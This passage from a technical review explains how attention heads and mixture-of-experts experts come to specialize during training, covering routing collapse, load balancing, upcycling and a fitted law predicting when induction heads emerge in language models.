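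Syntactic heads also emerged at all four learning rates tested, which covered an eightfold range. The number of sequences required can still depend on the learning rate, since early stopping chooses only among the models produced during a particular run. The experiment supports a threshold but does not establish a universal value for it. The score uses only the best head, so it shows that at least one head has aligned with syntax but not how the other heads divide the work.

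### Different heads that have not specialized

A finite experiment cannot show that such a rise is a phase transition in the strict sense. Catteau and colleagues therefore analysed the token-finding task with a fixed training set of N sequences. They looked for the weights that minimize the training loss plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ, in the limit where N and D grow with α = N/D fixed.

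For two heads in the flipping version, they found three phases:

| Phase | Overlaps with the constant feature | Overlaps with the flipping feature | Are the heads different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equal | zero | no |
| Differentiated but unspecialized | equal | zero | yes |
| Specialized | equal | opposite signs | yes |

In the differentiated but unspecialized phase, the heads differ only in directions unrelated to either feature. These differences fit accidental patterns in the training sequences.

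This phase appears only when weight decay is weak, and it can increase the amount of data the heads need to specialize. Strong weight decay also increases that amount, because it penalizes the overlaps themselves. For some dataset sizes, the heads therefore specialize only at intermediate values of λ. This complicates the earlier finding that weight decay makes units more alike, because a moderate amount can also remove the differences that hinder specialization.

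In the Gaussian version, with enough weight decay and two heads per feature, the heads learn the strongest feature at one critical value of α and each weaker feature at a higher value. These transitions are all continuous, like those of ReLU hidden units. Before the first transition, adding data initially increases the test error because the model fits noise without having learned any feature.

The order from strong to weak is a property of the weights that minimize the objective, so it does not depend on the course of training. Catteau and colleagues found a similar order in a transformer that predicted the next token in artificial sequences. Each token depended on three groups of earlier positions of decreasing importance, and models trained on larger datasets used more of the groups. BERT-Small showed no such order, since its scores for the four most common grammatical relations all rose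 at about the same dataset size. This is consistent with the theory, in which features of equal strength appear together, but the series of transitions remains unconfirmed for natural language.

The attention model needs more data to detect a feature than the best possible method does. In the Gaussian version, an ideal estimator, given the process that generates the data, can begin to detect a feature once α exceeds 1/ν². For feature strengths ν = 5 and 4, these limits are 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences when D = 4,000.

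These results rely on the replica method and assume replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this problem. Catteau and colleagues checked them by training models from random initial weights, with ten seeds per setting, and the errors and overlaps matched the predicted best solutions. Gradient-based training reached the specialized state in the cases they tested, unlike the efficient algorithm for networks with many sign units, which got stuck. They caution that replica symmetry needs particular scrutiny when weight decay is weak, where the differentiated but unspecialized phase occurs.

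### One curvature sets both the data and the time

Catteau and colleagues also connect the critical amount of data to the specialization time. Let C be the curvature that drives the heads apart along the strongest feature, and let |m| be the size of their overlaps with it. In the Gaussian version with strong weight decay and a lot of data, the training objective near zero overlap, divided by D, is

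constant + ½(λ − αC)|m|².

If α is below λ/C, any overlap raises the objective, so the heads stay at zero. Above λ/C, the heads can lower the objective by specializing. When the model instead trains on fresh data without weight decay, the overlaps grow at the rate C, so the specialization time is roughly ln(√D/η)/C. In the appropriate limits, therefore,

critical α / λ = specialization time / ln(√D/η) = 1/C.

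For softmax heads, the Hessian formula gives C = Bν₁, where ν₁ is the variance of the strongest feature. The growth rate is half the earlier one because Catteau and colleagues define the loss with an extra factor of ½. With two heads, five tokens and ν₁ = 8, C is 0.384 and 1/C is about 2.6. If λ = 3 and D = 5,000, the heads need about 7.8 sequences per dimension, or 39,000 in total. If training on fresh data starts with η = 0.001, they specialize at about time 29.

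Catteau and colleagues simulated this case with ten runs on fresh data and five fixed datasets. Specialization occurred at about the same rescaled value in both settings, close to 1/C.

Both settings depend on the curvature C, so a change to the task that doubles C would halve both the critical amount of data and the specialization time. The formula still does not convert a dataset size directly into a training time, because other factors affect only one of the two. Doubling λ doubles the amount of data needed but does not affect training on fresh data without weight decay, and smaller initial weights delay specialization without changing which weights minimize the objective.

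The derivation covers only the first feature learned and requires strong weight decay and very small initial weights. Catteau and colleagues expect the two rescaled values to differ outside these limits, but think the mechanism would stay the same. They also note that some abrupt changes during training may have no counterpart when dataset size is varied.

### When each head gets its own job

In models of in-context learning, heads can divide the work more cleanly. In-context learning means using examples in the input to solve a new problem without changing the weights. A common test is linear regression, where the model reads N pairs (x, y) with y = w·x and must predict y for another x, with a different w in every sequence.

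Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analysed this task for heads without the softmax function. Let b be the average of y·x over the examples in the input. They compared two ways of writing the contribution of head i to the prediction:

- **Merged key and query:** vᵢ · (b·Uᵢx), where Uᵢ is a matrix.
- **Separate key and query:** vᵢ · (b·kᵢ) · (qᵢ·x), where kᵢ and qᵢ are vectors.

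Both versions can represent the same functions if they have at least as many heads as input dimensions, but they learn differently. When training starts from small weights, the merged version's loss plateaus once and then drops abruptly, while the separate version's loss drops several times. At each of these drops, the key of one head aligns with a new principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction of largest variance.

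The difference comes from how heads grow while they are small. A merged head multiplies two trainable parts, so small heads keep their relative sizes as they grow, like units with quadratic utility. The gradient for each Uᵢ is also the same matrix multiplied by vᵢ, so merged heads that start small become near multiples of one another. A head with a separate key and query multiplies three trainable parts, which corresponds to cubic utility, so one head can learn a direction while the others are still tiny.

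For inputs with D dimensions, the separate version has 2^D possible stopping points, one for each subset of the principal directions. Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of them, because it adds directions in order of strength. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four heads, 31 examples per sequence and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theory predicts plateaus at losses of about 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of about 0.14. Six runs starting from different random weights followed the predicted levels.

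In practice, heads usually have keys and queries of higher rank, so one head can represent several directions. These directions share a value weight, and some of the plateaus become shorter. Zhang and colleagues also saw single and multiple drops in the corresponding softmax models, which suggests that this contrast does not depend on removing the softmax.

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied softmax heads trained on several independent regression tasks at once. They proved that training has three phases when there are more heads than tasks. During a warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialize in one task. In a brief emergence phase, this specialization increases rapidly and the loss drops. The weights then converge, with one head providing most of the output for each task.

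The initial weights determine which head learns which task. When there are as many heads as tasks, the best single-head model has H times the error of the multi-head model, where H is the number of heads. However, the proof assumes that each head's key and query weights start out equal and that the weight matrices already line up with the structure of the tasks. The theorem therefore explains how heads compete for tasks that their weights already distinguish, but not how they learn the boundaries between tasks.

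*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that, depending on the numbers of heads and tasks, softmax attention can also handle several tasks through superposition rather than dedicating a head to each.

| Model | What a head learns | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one token, softmax | a mixture of features | strongest feature first |
| Finding one token, Bayes-softmax | usually one feature | strongest feature first |
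| Regression, linear attention, merged | nearly the same as the other heads, up to scale | all directions in one drop |
| Regression, linear attention, separate rank-one key and query | one principal direction | strongest direction first |
| Several regressions, softmax, special initial weights | one task | a brief emergence phase |

In the models with several features of different strength, heads learn the stronger features first, except in the merged version. Whether a head corresponds to one feature depends on the task and on details of the attention layer. The effect of superfluous heads also varies between models. According to Sagitova and colleagues, they add lasting noise when a softmax layer has to find one token, but are harmless in the regression models when the system is large.

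### Measuring heads in a trained language model

In a language model, the features are unknown, so researchers cannot calculate overlaps. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead measured how precisely training had to set each head's weights. They studied a small transformer with two attention layers and no other hidden layers, trained to predict the next token of text.

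The local learning coefficient describes how the loss behaves around the current weights. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the current loss. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)] as t approaches zero.

This λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves, and is unrelated to the strength of weight decay. If the loss is w² for a single weight w and the permitted error is t, the permitted range of w has length 2√t and the coefficient is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the coefficient is ¼, because the weight can vary more before the loss changes much. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

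Wang and colleagues refined the coefficient in two ways. The weight-refined version varies the weights of one head and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. They estimated both by taking noisy gradient steps around the current weights and recording the average rise in loss.

The estimation method assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true values are also unknown for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values.

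The heads' weight-refined curves looked similar early in training but later diverged in line with the heads' functions. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves automatically by shape, the groups matched the head types they had separately identified from the heads' behaviour. These types included heads that attend to the previous token, induction heads, and heads that memorize multigrams (common sequences of tokens that may have gaps). In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorize more multigrams, while heads with lower ones tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets.

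On its own, the weight-refined coefficient measures differentiation but not specialization, because two heads can be equally complex and still do different things. Two induction heads, for example, had almost identical weight-refined values at the end of training, but one had a much higher value when measured on code. When Wang and colleagues disabled that head, the worst-affected predictions tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This was less true when they disabled the other head. The two heads had therefore specialized further within the same general role. Training on code may have caused this, but testing it directly would require retraining the model on different data.

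Some heads also changed roles after they had specialized. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to predict a set of multigrams. By the end of training, disabling it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which also depended on a head in the second layer. When researchers altered only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head, they found that the second-layer head had come to rely on this signal for nested brackets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads had stopped helping to predict some simple multigrams and instead supported more complex predictions in the second layer. A head's role can therefore depend on which checkpoint researchers examine.

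## How do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model come to differ?

Every hidden unit and attention head in a layer processes every input, but each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes only the tokens that a router sends it. Two experts can therefore learn from different data even if their weights start out identical. Routing is another way to break the symmetry between experts, but it can also leave most of them unused.

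### How the router selects experts

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a router with one weight vector per expert. An expert's score is the inner product of its weight vector and the token's vector x. The router keeps the k highest scores, and a softmax turns them into gate values that add up to 1. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate value.

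Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts get gate values of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do no computation for this token and learn nothing from it.

Besides permutation, the layer has a second symmetry. Adding the same vector to every expert's router weights leaves the output unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proves that, conversely, under certain conditions, two layers that compute the same function must have the same experts, apart from their order, and router weights that differ only by such a shift.

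### How a small lead grows

Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to end up giving large weights to the same few experts. The process reinforces itself:

1. Random initial weights give one expert slightly more tokens than the others.
2. The extra training makes this expert better.
3. Selecting it now lowers the loss more, so training raises its scores.
4. It receives still more tokens, while the others fall behind and may eventually receive none.

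Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this loop to two experts with one overall score each. Selecting an expert raises its score with strength a, and both scores decay at rate γ. A softmax with temperature T turns the scores into shares of the tokens. On average, the difference y between the scores follows

dy/dt = a · tanh(y/2T) − γy.

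A small lead grows at rate a/(2T) − γ, so it fades if a is below 2γT and grows if a is above it. With a = 3 and γ = T = 1, the rate is 0.5. The table shows what happens if expert 1 starts with 51% of the tokens.

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's share | 51% | 53% | 57% | 68% | 82% | 90% | 93% |

Expert 1's only advantage is its initial lead, but that lead is then hard to reverse. If some feature of the data pushes y steadily towards expert 2, expert 1 still receives most of the tokens unless that push exceeds about 0.42.

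The scores in this model do not depend on the token, so the experts can differ only in how much work they get. A real router scores each token separately, so experts can take different kinds of token. Kiselev also trained a small model with this kind of router on a target that followed one line for negative inputs and another for positive inputs. The two experts split the inputs at a point near zero. When Kiselev added a strong constant bias towards one expert, that expert took all the inputs and the error rose.

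### Why neglected experts recover slowly

A neglected expert may still be better for some tokens, but the softmax weakens the signal that would bring it back. A gradient step changes an expert's score in proportion to its probability p, and the change in score then changes p by an amount that is again proportional to p. For two experts, if the neglected one has a constant advantage, the result is

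dp/dt ∝ p²(1 − p)².

When an expert's routing probability starts very small, its recovery time is inversely proportional to that starting probability, so an expert that starts at 0.01% takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 0.1%. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) derives this result and shows that with more than two experts, the recovery time can instead grow only logarithmically as the starting probability decreases. It also proves, for a simple model with trainable experts, that no expert's probability shrinks to zero, although it can stay small for a long time. These results assume that every expert keeps receiving gradients, but with top-k selection, an expert that the router never selects receives none.

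Xu and colleagues tested how a neglected expert recovers in a small transformer with eight experts per layer and no load balancing. They lowered one expert's average routing probability to between 0.5% and 4%, then measured how long it took to return to 5%. The average was about 796 steps, counting unrecovered cases as 1,024. When they removed the difference between the router gradients that this expert and a competitor received from one class of news articles, recovery took 44 steps longer on average. An advantage on a particular kind of text therefore helps a neglected expert recover, though it was not the main cause here.

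### Keeping the load even

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores and a penalty to the loss. To compute the penalty, they summed each expert's gate values over a batch, divided the standard deviation of these totals by their mean, squared the result, and multiplied it by a constant. For two experts with totals of 93 and 7, the squared ratio is 0.74, and for equal totals it is zero. An expert can reach a high total from a few examples with large gate values, so a second penalty evens out the number of examples each expert receives.

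A common later version, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes, is

n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ),

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the selections and Pᵢ its average router probability. With shares and probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07, it equals 1.74, compared with 1 for an even split. A weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one can interfere with the main task.

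*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids this conflict by giving each expert an adjustable bias. After every batch, the method lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts the router selects. If two experts score 0.60 and 0.55 but have biases of −0.1 and +0.1, the router selects the second, but its gate value still depends on the original 0.55.

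*Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) traces the first use of bias balancing to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that, among recent models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with an auxiliary loss, while Moonlight and Trinity Mini were balanced without one.

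Both methods leave the permutation symmetry intact, because the penalty treats all experts alike and a swap can include the biases. But balancing can stop a lead in total load from growing. In Kiselev's model, balancing feedback of strength ρ reduces a to a − ρ. With a = 3 and ρ = 1.5, the growth rate falls from 0.5 to −0.25, and the 51% share returns to 50%. Even with balanced loads, the router can still send different kinds of token to different experts.

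### Equal load does not imply different jobs

Suppose two experts share a batch of 500 code tokens and 500 English tokens. One expert could take all the code and the other all the English, or each could take half of the code and half of the English. Each expert processes 500 tokens either way, so a balancing method that counts tokens treats both splits the same.

Experts can specialize completely even when the load is split very unevenly among them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, trained eight experts on 16,000 artificial examples from four clusters. Each expert initially received about 2,000 examples. In one run that reached 100% test accuracy, four experts ended up with one cluster each, and the other four received no examples.

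Balancing within very small batches can even prevent specialization. When a batch contains only code, an even load requires the router to spread code over all the experts. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which balancing within small batches produced a model that used its experts the same way for different topics. As a possible explanation, they prove in a simplified model that balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which can include the topic when the batch is small.

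### What experts specialize in

Shazeer and colleagues found that experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning. Newer measurements suggest that the roles are less distinct. The router's scores are a linear function of a token's hidden state (its vector inside the model), so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five language models, but also found that tokens with very different hidden states can get similar scores. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, but there was less overlap in later layers.

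*RouterInterp* (2026) looks for the features that best predict when the router selects an expert. It takes the top 20 features for each expert and groups them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have one group, but experts averaged 10.8 groups in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Both averages are only slightly below what random assignment would give, so the features for each expert share at most a weak theme.

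Some experts are also active across most subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) identifies a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of subject areas. Differences between subjects show up mainly in the remaining experts.

Another way to measure specialization is to disable experts and see how much performance drops. By this measure, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds less specialization in models with more experts. Dropout also reduces specialization, even though it can make units that start out identical differ.

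Making experts more distinct does not necessarily improve a model. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies a small emotion classifier that has seven experts but may effectively use fewer than two. Changing the router's input made the routing 2.23 times as diverse, as measured by entropy, and led different experts to handle different emotions. Accuracy did not detectably improve, but the original model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 72% across six seeds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain.

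### Upcycling: experts that start as copies

Upcycling turns a trained dense model, which has no separate experts, into a mixture-of-experts model. It copies a trained layer into every expert, adds a router with random weights and continues training. The experts start out identical, so any later differences between them arise from the routing.

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that when two experts are identical, the output does not depend on how the router divides the input between them. The router's first division of the tokens therefore reflects its random initial weights rather than how well each expert handles them. The experts then diverge because they train on different tokens.

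In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) usually replaced half of the eligible layers in a trained language or image model with sets of 32 experts, each starting as a copy of the layer it replaced. One upcycled image model needed 13% more training time to gain a percentage point of accuracy, compared with 58% for the dense original. But a language model trained from scratch with experts caught up with the upcycled one after about 120% of the dense model's training budget. Komatsuzaki and colleagues attribute the from-scratch model's faster progress partly to a higher learning rate and partly to experts that could develop independently from the beginning. Adding a little random noise to each copy in the upcycled model had almost no effect, and adding too much made the model worse.

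*OLMoE* (2024) reports a similar comparison with eight experts and 610 billion more training tokens, after which the developers decided against upcycling. They suggest that the copied weights may already suit a dense model so well that they leave little room for exploration.

Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, tested whether making the copies less alike would help. For each expert, they picked half the hidden neurons at random and redrew all their weights, keeping the original mean and standard deviation. Any two experts then shared about a quarter of the original neurons. All the models in the table had eight experts, with two active per token, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 Japanese and English tasks.

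| How the experts started | Small model (8×152M) | Larger model (8×1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model random | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the neurons redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All expert weights redrawn, rest of the model copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

Fully random experts beat exact copies at both sizes, so over a long training run, the knowledge in the copied layers helped less than letting the experts develop differently. Redrawing half of the copied neurons and keeping the rest worked best. In shorter runs, redrawing 10% or 25% of the neurons looked promising early on, but redrawing 50% overtook both. Noise helped here, unlike in Komatsuzaki and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because it was large enough to change the copies substantially.

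With a balancing loss computed over the whole model, the router relied on two of the eight experts, which had started as exact copies, and hardly used the others. Balancing each layer separately made the routing almost uniform in all but the last layer. Training loss and task scores over 40 billion tokens were about the same with either method. Using eight experts instead of two therefore brought no clear benefit, which suggests that the copies still performed much the same function.

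Randomly reinitializing half the neurons produced experts that favoured Japanese, English or code, as did training from scratch. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that this specialization probably contributed to the partly reinitialized models' higher scores. It can't be the only cause, because the models trained from scratch also had specialized experts and scored lowest.

### When experts provably separate

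Kang and Oh described expert specialization as a phase transition in 1996, according to Kiselev. With few training examples, their experts shared the same role, but once the number of examples passed a critical value, the router divided the inputs between them.

Chen and colleagues study a classification task in which each input belongs to a cluster and has several parts. One part carries a signal whose sign gives the correct label, another identifies the cluster, and a third carries a misleading signal that belongs to a different cluster. A network has to know the cluster to tell which signal matters. They prove that when both signals have the same range of strengths, a single expert is wrong at least 12.5% of the time, whereas a mixture of experts with a cubic activation function, trained by gradient descent, reaches almost zero error.

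The proof divides training into two stages. In the exploration stage, the router's weights start at zero, so random noise in its scores initially spreads the examples evenly among the experts. Each expert learns the cluster whose label signal best matches its initial weights, through the same rich-get-richer growth that occurs without a router. In the second stage, the router learns to send each cluster to the experts that have learned it. In upcycling, by contrast, the router divides the tokens before the experts differ.

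Initial differences between experts grow only if the experts are nonlinear. While the router still treats all experts alike, linear experts receive nearly the same updates whatever their own weights are, so their differences stay about the same size. In ten runs by Chen and colleagues with eight experts and four clusters, cubic experts averaged 99.5% accuracy and linear ones 93.0%, although linear experts could in principle solve the task. They also measured how mixed each expert's data were, on a scale from 0 for a single cluster to 1.39 for an even mix. Cubic experts scored 0.10 and linear ones 1.30.

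The theorem requires more experts than clusters, so that every cluster has at least one expert that initially favours it. If each expert is equally likely to favour any of four clusters, the chance that at least one cluster has no such expert is 38% with eight experts and 4% with 16. The chance that every cluster would have one in all ten runs with eight experts is below 1%, and guessing on one cluster would lower a run's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Since average accuracy was 99.5%, training must sometimes produce an expert for a cluster that none initially favoured.

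The training procedure in the proof also rescales the gradients so that every expert takes steps of the same size, however many examples it receives. This removes the feedback loop that causes collapse, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training would avoid collapse.

Later work describes similar stages. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) studies a teacher-student setup, in which the student expert with the largest initial overlap with a teacher expert aligns with it while the other overlaps are still small. This helps prevent several student experts from taking the same role, and the router's weights align soon afterwards. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) also finds that initial alignment determines the specialist, while other neurons remain at a saddle point. The training procedure in its proof resets the experts once the router has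 learned, which ordinary training does not do.

Whether separate experts are useful depends on the data. Chen and colleagues compared a single ResNet18 with a mixture of four. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was no better, with 95.3% accuracy against 95.5% for the single network. They then changed the task to detecting whether an image had been rotated by 30 degrees, which gave the data a stronger cluster structure. On this task, the mixture reached 92.6% and the single network 88.2%.

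### Do the same roles recur with a different seed?

In Chen and colleagues' model, the roles come from the clusters in the data, and the initial weights influence which expert takes each role. Different seeds should then produce the same roles but can assign them to different experts. *PRISM* (2026) tests this in an image model that learns from several teacher models at once. It pairs experts across seeds so that their patterns of use match as closely as possible, then compares how often each teacher's training signal uses each expert. The qualitative pattern was the same across seeds: the teachers used clearly different groups of experts in the early and middle layers but shared more of them in the deepest layer.

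This supports the prediction for a task in which the teachers already suggest a division of labour. But the pairing step makes any two runs look more alike, so judging how strong the agreement is would require a comparison with randomly shuffled patterns.

Ordinary text has no such ready-made division. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained a small language model with 64 experts from five seeds and found that the loss varied by only about 0.01 on most text datasets. As with hidden units, a stable loss does not show that the experts' roles are stable across seeds. Upcycling would allow a more controlled test, since several runs could start from the same copied layer and differ only in the router's random weights.

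## Can the moment of specialization be predicted in language models?

The escape times in earlier sections depend on known features. In a language model, a forecast has to start from a role that researchers can detect without knowing the features. Induction heads are the best-studied example because they appear abruptly in models of very different sizes and can be detected with a simple test.

### How an induction head works

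Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Brandt" and, much later, the word "Ada" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Brandt" comes next. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains, it depends on a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Brandt" now also records that "Ada" came just before it.
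2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for positions that record a preceding "Ada", and so attends to "Brandt".
3. The induction head copies "Brandt" to the output.

The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

### Reading a date off a curve

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, detect these heads with the prefix-matching score, an earlier test from Olsson and colleagues. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. For each token in the copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed its first occurrence, and the head's score is the average of these measurements. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Grammar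 and familiar phrases cannot raise the score because the tokens are random.

At each checkpoint, the researchers take the highest score of any head in the model. Over training, this score stays near zero, rises steeply and then levels off. They fit three connected straight lines to the curve and take the first bend, where the rise starts, as the emergence point, so a method that waits for the score to pass a threshold would place emergence later.

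### The emergence law

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. To save computing power, they mostly changed one while holding the other fixed. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed induction heads. The remaining 29 models and six from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, gave 35 emergence points.

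A regression on the logarithms of these values gave the number of updates at emergence, U, and the number of tokens seen by then, N:

U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

N = U · B · C = exp(13.26) · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the three factors in the formula for N are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, so N is about 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so emergence should come after about 2,800 updates.

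With a larger batch or context size, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% and increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

The predicted date also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second formula to the point when the model's accuracy in completing repeated sequences starts to rise sharply. For the same batch size and context length, this formula gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times as many as the first. At least one attention head begins to attend to the right token well before the model reliably ranks that token first.

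### How accurate is the law?

Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the law's accuracy. Both counts contain the product B · C, which varies greatly between runs, so even a formula that predicted the same number of updates for every run would produce a positive correlation. Predicting the number of updates in runs left out of the fit is a better test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates.

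They also trained six configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the law's predictions with the three-seed averages, converted from logarithms. The last column gives one standard deviation.

| Batch | Context | Updates predicted by the law | Updates observed | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
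| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

Changing the seed moves the emergence point by at most about 16%, while the law is off by about a third for two of the configurations, so most of its error comes from the formula rather than from chance. The true spread between seeds could be somewhat larger than measured, because checkpoints near 46 million tokens are 10 million tokens apart, or about 610 updates with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024.

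The observed values also flatten at large batch sizes, which a power law cannot reproduce. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 reduces the number of updates by 70%, but increasing it from 128 to 512 reduces the number by only another 16%, where the law predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch hardly improves the gradient. The training schedule may also contribute. All runs lasted 1 billion tokens, so those with a batch size of 512 had only about 1,900 updates. The schedule had probably reduced their learning rate by more than a third by the time induction heads emerged.

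The law's coefficients depend on which runs are used to fit it. Refitting it to the six configurations in the table changes the exponent of B in the formula for updates from −0.37 to −0.47. The law omits the learning rate because all the newly trained models used the same peak value. In theory, escape times are inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the constant exp(13.26) probably holds only for similar training settings.

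Forming induction heads earlier does not always lead to a lower final loss. With the context length fixed at 1,024 and the same total number of tokens, batches larger than 64 produced induction heads after fewer updates, but a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final validation loss.

### Does model size matter?

Model size had almost no effect in the regression. The best estimate is that a model ten times larger needs 0.99 times as many updates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.33. This seems to conflict with *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), which found that previous-token heads start earlier in larger Pythia models. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so one might expect induction heads to start earlier too.

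The confidence interval does not rule out a moderate effect of model size. It is compatible with emergence up to 36% earlier in the largest of Trott's models (410 million parameters) than in the smallest (14 million). Such a difference would be hard to see in Pythia's checkpoints, because each relevant one comes about twice as late as the one before. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) lists them at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The law predicts emergence at about step 390 for all six Pythia models in the regression, which share a batch size and context size.

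An early previous-token head may also bring little benefit while the rest of the circuit is missing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) gave a small transformer perfect previous-token attention from the start of training. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, with a similar profile.

Nobody has fitted a comparable law for other kinds of head. Rivière and Trott studied heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Across the Pythia models, performance on this task changed markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, again early in training. Because all the models were trained with the same batch and context sizes, these results don't show whether the timing would follow the same formula.

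### Repeated word pairs decide whether the heads form

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues describe this recurrence with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat slept", three of the nine words are repeats (two of "the" and one of "cat"), so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of those three, the last "the", is followed by the same word as before ("cat"), so the reliability is also 0.33.

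The researchers then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text, set the two numbers to chosen values, and trained 60 small models with a context of 64 tokens. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When it was 0.1, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. In the fitted formula, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

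A frequency of 0.9 requires a reliability of 0.16, a frequency of 0.1 requires 0.37, and a frequency of 0.01 requires 0.89.

This boundary does not carry over to natural text. In the web text used for the emergence law, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and reliability of 0.07. Induction heads form on this text, even though the formula would require a reliability of about 0.30. The averages are probably misleading, because names and set phrases repeat far more reliably than most words. The artificial text applied the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic.

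A third experiment used fully synthetic sequences. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language. When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures detected some induction-like behaviour.

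In natural text, repetition mainly affected how steeply the score rose after emergence. Emergence also tended to come earlier with more repeated pairs, but with so few runs the trend was not statistically significant.

### What theory says about the timing

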